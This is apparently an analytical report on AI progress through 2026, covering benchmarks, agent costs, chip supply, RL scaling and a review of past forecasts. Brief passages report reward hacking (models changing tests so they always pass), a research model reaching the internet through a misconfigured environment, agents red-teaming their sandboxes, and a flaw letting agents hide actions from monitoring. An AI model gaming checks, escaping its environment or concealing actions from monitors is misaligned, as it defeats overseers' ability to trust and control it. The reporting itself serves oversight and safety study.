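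Grading by rubric is less reliable than checking a mathematical answer or running tests. The grading model may miss a false claim, or give points to a memo that mentions every criterion without doing the work well. RL reinforces whatever scores highly, including outputs that exploit these grading errors. A rising rubric score is therefore weak evidence of better work unless people who did not write the rubric agree that the work has improved.

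### Professional and open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good.

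When the benchmark came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

That is a sixfold increase in under a year, from a very low level, on work that wasn't scored automatically. Some of the increase came from better agent software, which the Center for AI Safety changed along with the models. Recent progress on freelance work has been fast, but the benchmark has no results from before reasoning models, so we can't use it to tell whether that progress has sped up.

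Scores on professional tasks can also overstate progress if developers have prepared their models for a particular benchmark. GDPval tests models on work from 44 occupations, and the data company Mercor has made an extended version. Mercor's *OTS held-out GDPval leaderboard* compares the two:

| Model | Original public tasks | Mercor's tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
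| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 comes last of the five models on the public tasks and first on Mercor's. Some developers may have tuned their models to the public tasks, or to similar ones. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, which would lower every score but wouldn't easily explain the change in ranking. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that new tasks are needed, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

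Computer use is another intermediate case, since it resembles office work but a program can often check the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the times come from simulations.

Epoch AI has tested models more directly, by giving them its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one of its researchers proposed choosing tasks that people do regularly and checking at intervals how well AI does them. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. This shows that a record ECI score doesn't guarantee acceptable work. It shows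 little about how fast models are improving, because a model can get much better and still not meet a pass-or-fail standard.

Models may also be weak at learning from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether a model improves by playing, and concluded that current models struggle to do so.

A single index can hide these differences. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the ECI into four abilities and compares models with people. On agentic tasks, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around summer 2026. On fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. The dates when models pass each human level are uncertain because four of the analysis's ten runs reached a different solution, which shifted the dates by months or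 years.

Revenue is a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, since customers decide for themselves whether a model is useful. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth speeds up. For example, if one company has revenue of $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

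### Faster, or still getting faster?

People often use "acceleration" to mean either that progress moved to a faster rate in 2024 and stayed there, or that the rate is still rising. The word is especially confusing for time horizons. If a horizon doubles every four months, it grows by more hours each time, but the usual logarithmic chart shows a straight line because the doubling time is constant.

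Since 2024, the best ECI score appears to have risen at a steady rate. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the result depends on which models are compared. Starting from o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini lowers the first rate to about 11.5 points a year, which would suggest that progress was still speeding up.

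A moderate acceleration could easily be hidden in these data. Suppose one index rises by a steady 14.5 points a year, while another starts at 12 points a year and speeds up by 2.5 points a year every year. Both gain 29 points in two years. After the first year they differ by only 1.25 points, much less than the uncertainty in a typical leading model's score. After four years, they would differ by 10 points.

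Individual releases are also a poor guide to the pace of progress, because a gap between them can look like a plateau and the next high score like an acceleration. No model beat Fable 5 on the ECI between early June and the end of August 2026, while the trend line rose by more than 3 points. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 in September, slightly above the line.

Claude Mythos Preview raised the same problem in April. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, close to the trend, while on Anthropic's version it represented about six months of progress in two. Todd suggests that Anthropic's version contains more agentic and coding tasks, whereas mathematics does more to separate the top models on Epoch AI's. He considered four explanations for Mythos's lead on agentic tasks:

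- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- Models were learning general skills that would make progress on long tasks keep speeding up.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company was improving its models three times as fast.

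Todd found the first two most plausible. He thought AI had probably sped up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, too little to explain Mythos. METR's later study makes a continuing acceleration at Anthropic more plausible than it was in April, but it doesn't show one across the industry.

Comparing new scores with Epoch AI's public trend is one way to test for a further speedup. If the trend continues to the end of 2026, it will reach 169.9, with a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.3 for the next record-setting model. One score above that range could come from an unusually large training run. Several in a row, from more than one developer, would be hard to reconcile with a steady 14 points a year, provided Epoch AI calculates the scores and the trend with the same method.

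## Do higher running costs hold progress back?

Most capability scores measure what a model can do, regardless of what it costs to run. An ability that costs $50,000 per task can raise a score as much as one that costs $5, but far fewer people will use it. High running costs could slow the spread of AI even while the best scores keep rising at the same rate.

### One payment or many

A developer pays for training once but for inference at every use. If training costs T, each answer costs r and customers ask for n answers, the average cost of an answer is

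T/n + r

Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce. With ten billion answers, the average cost, including training, is two cents per answer. Doubling the training budget adds one cent per answer, or only a tenth of a cent if customers ask for 100 billion answers. Making each answer 100 times longer raises the cost of producing it to about a dollar, however many answers customers ask for.

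Toby Ord argues that scaling inference compute changes the business of AI. Larger training runs could pay for themselves because developers gained more users and each user used the models more. Longer answers pay for themselves only if customers pay more per answer. Many subscribers pay $20 a month, or less than a dollar a day. If a developer used 1,000 times more inference compute per question and charged in proportion, these subscribers would pay hundreds of dollars a day. Ord guesses that most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. Once prices reached that limit, answers could get longer only as fast as computation gets cheaper.

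One reader replied that longer reasoning lets models do longer and more valuable jobs, so customers will pay more. That is plausible where a model replaces expensive work such as programming, and Ord agrees that some businesses might accept much higher prices. Someone who wants help with an email is less likely to pay more.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord examined what agents cost on METR's software tasks. He divided the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the time the task takes a human. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and attempting a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10, however long the agent runs.

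If time horizons triple every year and the cost of reaching them also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost instead rises ninefold a year, the hourly cost triples each year, and agents become less competitive with people even as they manage longer tasks.

Ord used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each agent's time horizon grows with the money spent per task. He could not use METR's total spending, because METR often keeps running a model long after its results have stopped improving. On each curve he marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. He admits the saturation threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

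| Worker | Hourly cost at a smaller budget | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | Roughly the same |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |

GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a task that takes a person 45 minutes, and $240 on one that takes two hours. The longer task takes a person 2.7 times as long but costs about 25 times as much to run.

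Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concludes that unsustainable growth in spending explains part of METR's trend, and that practical use will fall further behind the trend over time. He calls the evidence moderate.

The evidence is weakest on whether hourly costs rise over time. The chart covers few models, and Ord did not plot their costs against release dates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the much newer Grok 4 had the same lowest hourly cost, 40 cents. The high figures come from OpenAI's models, whose prices METR had apparently estimated from those of o1, and Ord suspects these figures may be several times too high. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, although models with longer time horizons still tend to use more tokens.

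Epoch AI adds that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out. The comparison therefore shows what a time horizon costs when a model first reaches it, and leaves out the cheaper models that reach it later.

Prices have to fall by a factor of 2.9 to bring o3's $350 down to the human rate of $120. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, that takes between five and a half and eight months. If the delay stays the same length, affordable time horizons would follow the same growth trend, some months behind.

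Ord's forecast of a widening gap requires each new horizon to appear at a higher hourly cost than the last. Suppose the initial hourly cost triples every year while the price of any given capability falls tenfold a year. The wait before ordinary users can afford a new capability then grows by nearly six months every year, so they take almost 18 months to see the progress that the best results make in a year. High running costs would then make progress in everyday use permanently slower than progress in test scores.

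### The price of a person

The usual reply, which Epoch AI credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that an agent's cost matters only relative to what a person would charge for the same task. A person who charges $120 an hour would cost $4,800 for forty hours of work, so an agent that does the job for $1,000 is cheap, even if last year's agents cost $10 per task.

The comparison also has to include failures. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure ability, describes a measure called cost-of-pass:

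cost per success = cost of one attempt / probability of success

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so GPT-5's two-hour task costs $480 per success, twice the $240 an engineer would charge. Grok 4 at its sweet spot costs 80 cents per successful hour, 1/150 of the engineer's rate. Both figures assume that a failed attempt does no damage, that a new attempt has the same chance of success, and that checking whether an attempt succeeded is free. Checking two hours of programming may take an engineer half an hour, which would cost $60.

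So agents can be far cheaper than people on shorter tasks but lose that advantage near the limits of their abilities. METR (2026) uses this pattern to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective. It applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If an agent could find the first 1% for $500 but would need $5,000 for the next, a sensible team would use the agent for the first and a person for the second.

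The measure treats agents and people as alternatives. As The Decoder points out, the study covers only AI working alone, while researchers normally use it as a tool. An agent too expensive to finish a project alone may still be worth using for parts of it.

### The same result gets cheaper

Epoch AI's main answer to Ord is that the cost of achieving a given result falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting used about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

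Developers achieve such savings by training smaller models to match older, larger ones, often through distillation, and by teaching models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software also reduces the computation per token, and newer chips make each operation cheaper. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

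It illustrates this with an AI that could perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at an initial price of $50,000:

| Time after the first success | Price if costs fall 10× a year | Price if costs fall 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| At first | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 year | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 years | $500 | $2,000 |
| 3 years | $50 | $400 |

If a web developer would charge $2,000 for the job, the AI becomes competitive after about 17 months at the faster rate and after two years at the slower one.

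Epoch AI says the fall in costs might slow because models below a certain size may never make good general agents, however well developers distil them. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may exceed the fall in the cost of useful work.

A larger Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, from September 2026, found that costs had fallen even faster, 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the study tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counted the tokens each model used. In early 2025, o3 cost about $0.30 per question at a certain score on GPQA Diamond, the test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

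Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by an average of 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later they fell by only 32% a quarter, or less than fivefold a year. The first large savings may therefore come sooner than in the $50,000 example, and later ones may take longer. Developers may train small models for these particular tests, a weakness the study shares with all benchmark comparisons.

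### The best result gets dearer

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of a given score and the cost of the record score in the same data. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

log(cost) = b0 + b1 × log(s/(1 − s)) + b2 × t

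Here s is the share of questions the model gets right and t is time in years, so b2 is the yearly change in the natural log of cost at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, b2 is about −1.67, which means the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The decline was 11.7-fold on the practice version of AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The SWE-bench result is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval ranges from a 47% yearly rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. All three figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The declines were smaller when the researchers included every model.

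Over the same period, the cost of running the record-setting model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold because each improvement on the record takes much more computation. In the paper's example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the record costs ten times as much as before. The estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, which partly explains the wide range.

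Comparing models at the same cost shows how much of the progress came from spending more. The measured rate of improvement falls by nearly half on GPQA Diamond, but by only 15 to 20% on the other two benchmarks, which test mathematics and programming. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL did more for those two fields, without directly making each answer more expensive.

Users who accept a slightly lower-scoring model can often save a lot of money. On one combined index in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol 59, but Sol cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55 at half of Sol's cost, or about a sixth of Fable's.

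### Why the measures disagree

In a hypothetical market, model A costs $10 per million tokens and uses a million tokens on a standard task. A year later, A's price is unchanged, and a new model, B, has the same price per token but does the standard task with 200,000 tokens. With five million tokens, B can also do a harder task that A could never do.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
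|---|---|---|---|
| Price of model A per million tokens | $10 | $10 | None |
| Average price per million tokens | $10 | $10 | None |
| Cheapest way to do the standard task | $10 | $2 | Down 5× |
| Cost of the hardest task any model can do | $10 | $50 | Up 5× |

All four rows describe the same market, and real studies differ in much the same way. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token of existing models fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It also estimates that the list price per token for a given level of capability, before any discounts, fell by about 40% a year, entirely because new models offered more capability at similar prices. This estimate comes from fitting list prices to each model's capability and the month.

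| Study | What it follows | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Lowest costs for a given score | Down 5–10× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of the record score | Up 3–18× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | Down 13× |
| Zhu | Price per token at a given capability | Down 1.7× |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | Unclear |

Part of the gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold exists because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman assume that users always switch to the cheapest one. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing among the more capable models, and its price per token still fell only 2.3-fold a year. Price per token also doesn't reflect savings from using fewer tokens. Between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the price per token rose about threefold, while the cost of the same FrontierMath score fell to a third. The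 studies also cover different years and levels of difficulty, and costs have fallen faster for harder results.

The price per completed task would be the closest measure of what a customer pays, but nobody has yet measured it well over time. The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, reported a result, but the November revision withdrew it. In the revision, one estimate is that the price per task rose by about 36% a year, and another is that it fell by about 38%. Both margins of error range from a large fall to a large rise. Zhu also had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to all earlier months, so the data can't show whether models became more or less wordy. These estimates are not evidence that completed tasks have stopped getting cheaper.

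The prices of existing models can also fall suddenly. On 30 July 2026, at the end of Zhu's period, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. OpenAI attributes the cut to efficiency gains (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

### What high costs delay

High running costs do little to delay a first demonstration, because a company has to pay for it only once. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on its most expensive o3 run on the ARC-AGI puzzles. A large company can easily afford that, but it couldn't afford indefinite growth at the recent pace. If the cost of a record result kept rising tenfold a year, $3,000 per task would become $3 million after three years. High costs limit independent testing sooner, since running SWE-bench Verified on some models already costs thousands of dollars, which is a lot for an academic group.

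Higher running costs delay wide use the most. If a capability first appears at 100 times an acceptable price and costs fall five- to tenfold a year, the price takes two to three years to become acceptable. Customers who stay with a familiar model wait longer. Agents also make many requests per task, so cheaper requests don't guarantee a smaller bill. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the inference cost of a process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028, despite more efficient models.

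Research inside laboratories falls between the two. A laboratory can justify an expensive agent more easily than most customers can, because a better training method benefits every later model. But RL consists largely of inference, since the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. If attempts become ten times longer and the price of computation stays the same, a fixed budget pays for a tenth as many. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to slow both RL and the testing of new ideas. Other gains appear to have outweighed this effect so far, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since late 2025 as before.

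## How much room is left, and how past predictions have fared

If each RL attempt takes more compute, a lab can still train on the same number of attempts by increasing its total compute. How long it can keep doing so depends first on how fast the world's supply of AI chips grows.

### The supply of chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. It has grown at roughly that rate since 2024, after growing sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

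These figures cover new chips, not all the chips in use. If chip makers add 100 units of capacity in one year, then 250, 625 and 1,563 in the next three, the total in use goes from 100 to 350, 975 and 2,538. That is growth of 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. This helps explain why Epoch AI also found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing at the present rate, growth in the total will gradually slow to 2.5-fold a year.

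A single company can grow faster than that by taking a larger share. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, image generators, systems that choose posts and advertisements, and other uses. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year.

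In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the supply of chips.

Money could run short sooner. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of the largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter. Once the leading laboratories have most of the chips, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only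 if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, because even constant spending adds chips every year, and the chips keep improving.

Chip factories are another constraint. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), guessed that AI chips already took up about 15% of manufacturing capacity, which would leave room for fewer than three doublings before the industry needs more factories. He expected growth in compute to slow by about 2029, and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, however, identifies the bottlenecks in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, rather than processor factories.

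The outlook for RL is somewhat better than these totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of RL consists of running the model to produce attempts, so chips that run agents more efficiently allow more attempts with the same nominal compute.

### When RL fills the budget

RL can grow faster than a developer's total compute only while it is a small part of the total. If RL compute grows tenfold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, RL's share quadruples every year. The time it takes to reach some maximum share is

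years = log(maximum share / starting share) / log(RL growth / total growth)

Pretraining, experiments and customers need compute too, so this estimate assumes RL can take at most half of the total. If RL's share quadruples each year, it would take 2.8 years (log 50 / log 4) to reach half from 1%, or 1.2 years from 10%.

| Year | Total compute | RL compute, starting at 1% | RL compute, starting at 10% |
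|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 250 | 10 (4%) | 100 (40%) |
| 2 | 625 | 100 (16%) | 313 (50%) |
| 3 | 1,563 | 781 (50%) | 781 (50%) |
| 4 | 3,906 | 1,953 (50%) | 1,953 (50%) |

If RL's starting share of compute were ten times smaller, it would reach the limit only 20 months later. Once RL makes up half of the total, it grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the rest. That is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of one, so if each tenfold increase still brings the same gain, RL's yearly contribution falls by 60%.

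Growth in compute for the company's other work slows earlier. In the example where RL starts at 10% of compute, the amount left for everything else rises from 90 to 150 in the first year, an increase of two-thirds, while the total grows by 150%. A developer that scales RL quickly may therefore have to slow the growth of its pretraining.

RL compute grew much faster than tenfold a year at first. OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much RL compute as o1 within four months. At that rate, RL's share of a compute budget growing 2.5-fold a year would rise from 1% to half in about eight months, or from 10% to half in about three.

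Research agents will run into the same limit. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If such agents used 0.1% of a company's compute and their use kept doubling monthly, they would need half of the company's compute after about ten months, even with the total growing 2.5-fold a year.

Outsiders can't tell how close the leading laboratories are to the limit, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish how they divide training compute between pretraining and RL. The estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's chart for Grok 4, which has no numbers but shows equal amounts, are still the best public evidence, and both date from 2025. If a laboratory did publish a percentage, it would also need to say which compute it had counted. Epoch AI points out that developers may run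 many experiments to find useful problems and scoring methods, and that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI counts any of that compute.

Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes Chetan Rane, head of RL environments at Scale AI, a data company whose customers include DeepMind and Meta. Rane says that over half of the company's training work involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This shows strong demand for RL tasks, but it is weak, indirect evidence about compute, because a laboratory can run a huge pretraining job without buying anything from Scale AI.

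### Enough tasks to practise on

In May 2025, Greenblatt thought a shortage of useful environments was holding back RL more than a shortage of chips. He expected companies to fix this quickly, but noted that the pace depends on how they make the environments. If people build most of them by hand, RL can grow only as fast as companies can hire and pay those people. If programs or models generate them, the supply can grow with compute.

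Hand-built environments get expensive at scale. Khatri and colleagues had 53,000 mathematics problems. Suppose a developer needs as many environments for office work, and an expert earning $100 an hour takes four hours to build each one. They would cost $21 million. Ten times as many would cost $212 million, and a hundred times as many would cost $2.1 billion. A leading laboratory could easily afford the first two amounts, but the third would compete with its spending on chips.

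Some work is harder to imitate than one would expect from a four-hour job. Kantrowitz describes an environment for banking websites whose builders have to allow for almost every step a user might take. Rane says that models apply only some of what they learn to new situations, so a developer may need separate environments to train a model to do accounting and to book concert tickets.

Greenblatt also asked whether reward hacking would slow the supply of environments. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring, for example by changing a test so that it always passes. Developers have to find and repair these faults, and more capable models find more of them to exploit. Laboratories don't disclose how many environments they have, what share are generated by models, or how many they discard.

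A developer can use more compute without adding environments by making the tasks longer. If each attempt takes ten times as many tokens, the same set of tasks uses about ten times the compute, but longer attempts take more time.

### The time long attempts take

A model writes its tokens one after another, so adding processors lets it make more attempts at once but does not necessarily make any single attempt faster. In an invented example, a model writes 50 tokens a second and an RL run takes 500 steps, and each step has to wait for its attempts to finish.

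| Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt | Time for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days |

The estimate leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for a program to run. An agent that trains a small neural network as part of its task may wait hours for the result, however fast it generates text.

Another drawback of long runs is that a developer can't easily add methods discovered after the run has started. Greenblatt guessed that better methods were equivalent to 4.5 times more compute each year. At that rate, methods improve 1.6-fold during a 116-day run. He therefore expected training runs to stay the same length or get shorter, although he recognised that longer RL tasks could make them longer.

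Developers can start new attempts before finishing training on the old ones, as in the ScaleRL recipe. This keeps the processors busy, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. Faster chips help more directly, and compute extrapolation would help most, since a model trained on one-hour tasks could then work productively for a day. No leading laboratory publishes how long its training attempts are, so outsiders can only guess how severe this limit is.

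### Text and larger pretraining runs

The limit on pretraining text depends mainly on how much of the world's text is good enough. Caputo's figure was 300 trillion tokens in total. With 20 tokens per parameter, that would be enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, and the 6ND rule gives 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP to train it. Compute grows with the square of the amount of text when model size grows in step, so a smaller supply of good text lowers the limit sharply:

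| Share of the text worth using | Tokens | Largest balanced training run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| A third | 100 trillion | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
| A tenth | 30 trillion | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs used more than 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year from 10^26 FLOP, runs would reach the lowest of these limits in 2026 and the highest in 2029. Developers can exceed the limits by repeating good text, having models reword it, or training a larger model on the same text at lower efficiency. The leading laboratories do not disclose how many tokens they use or how many of those tokens are model-generated.

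There is better evidence on whether larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile. In May 2025, Greenblatt found the largest ones disappointing and asked whether the returns were "mostly dead". He also suggested that these runs might look worse than they were, because GPT-4.5 had probably received little effective RL, which is inconvenient on so large a model, and xAI's Grok 3 seemed too small for the compute used to train it. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 counts against the idea that the returns had disappeared, though better data may explain part of it.

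Data centres big enough for larger runs also exist. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year). So a developer can plan larger runs for now, if it is willing to take the compute from RL and customers.

### Training pauses

A company can also stop training for safety reasons, even when it has the chips and data to continue. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got onto the internet, with limited access, through a mistake in how its environment was configured, and the company paused training of its strongest models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws the agents found. RL training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after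 the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI had already paused some of its RL training for two weeks in August. Anthropic also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks that summer.

Even if OpenAI's two pauses had halted all of its progress for 25 days, the company would have lost only about one point on the ECI at the current rate of 14 points a year. That is too little to detect in a single model's score.

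Stricter security may have a longer-lasting effect. OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked, so agents that need to practise on websites presumably have to use copies. Further pauses are possible. METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

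An agreed slowdown would matter far more than these pauses. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for leading labs to slow down voluntarily, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

### Four predictions and their results

Several people have used these limits to predict when progress would slow. Four of their predictions are old enough to check, at least in part:

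| Prediction | Made in | Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: companies have room for about 30 times as much RL compute as o3 used | May 2025 | RL compute of later models | Unresolved, because laboratories do not publish it |
| Epoch AI: RL compute catches up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year, and progress may then slow | 2025 | RL's share of compute; growth of the ECI | Catch-up reported for one model, no slowdown visible |
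| Ord: RL may bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, and then cheap scaling ends | October and November 2025 | Gains after GPT-5; RL's share of compute | Large gains came, end of cheap scaling unconfirmed |
| Time horizons start to slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027 | February 2026 | METR's time horizons | No slowdown on other measures, METR's tasks too short to tell |

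Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI had used about as much compute for o3's RL as for GPT-4's pretraining. A further 30-fold increase would cover one and a half generations, if each used ten times the compute of the last. The room for scaling also grows as companies buy chips. He expected training compute to grow 3.5-fold a year, so room for a 30-fold increase in May 2025 would become room for about a 200-fold increase over o3 by November 2026. A developer could therefore have scaled up RL a hundredfold since o3 without contradicting his estimates.

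Greenblatt was less successful at predicting how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz reports that he had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI alone made progress about 1.6 times as fast. If METR is right, Greenblatt underestimated the main cause of faster progress, even though he had studied the limits closely.

xAI's chart suggests that RL caught up with pretraining at one company by July 2025, well within the year Epoch AI had predicted. The slowdown Epoch AI also predicted hasn't appeared, since the best ECI score rose by about 16 points between August 2025 and September 2026, in line with the trend. Either the leading laboratories had not yet exhausted the easy increases in RL, or they had and something else kept progress going, which Epoch AI had allowed for. Its more confident claim, that o3 was very unlikely to be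 the ceiling, was clearly right.

Ord didn't define how large a jump has to be, so his prediction is easy to satisfy. The record ECI score rose about 13 points in the first year of reasoning models, from o1-mini to GPT-5, and about 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. RL doesn't account for all of these gains, because pretraining improved over the same period. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This fits Ord's broader view that research matters more than before, but it doesn't show that compute has become less useful.

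The February 2026 forecaster reasoned that time horizons grew quickly in 2024 and 2025 because RL was being scaled up. The forecaster expected RL to make up a sizable share of compute soon, and doubling times to then lengthen from about 3.5 months to the earlier seven. Two years of this temporary faster trend, of the kind described at the start, would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, a lead of roughly two years.

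From the 14-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the fast trend would reach about 100 hours in ten months and the slow one about 38. Both are beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Todd's estimate of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring would put that model ahead of both trends, but the estimate rests on other benchmarks. AISI's 4.2-month doubling time for the 80% horizon is closer to the fast trend. The forecast for 2026 therefore looks wrong so far, though METR's own data can't confirm that, and the forecaster didn't expect a full return to the old pace until 2027.

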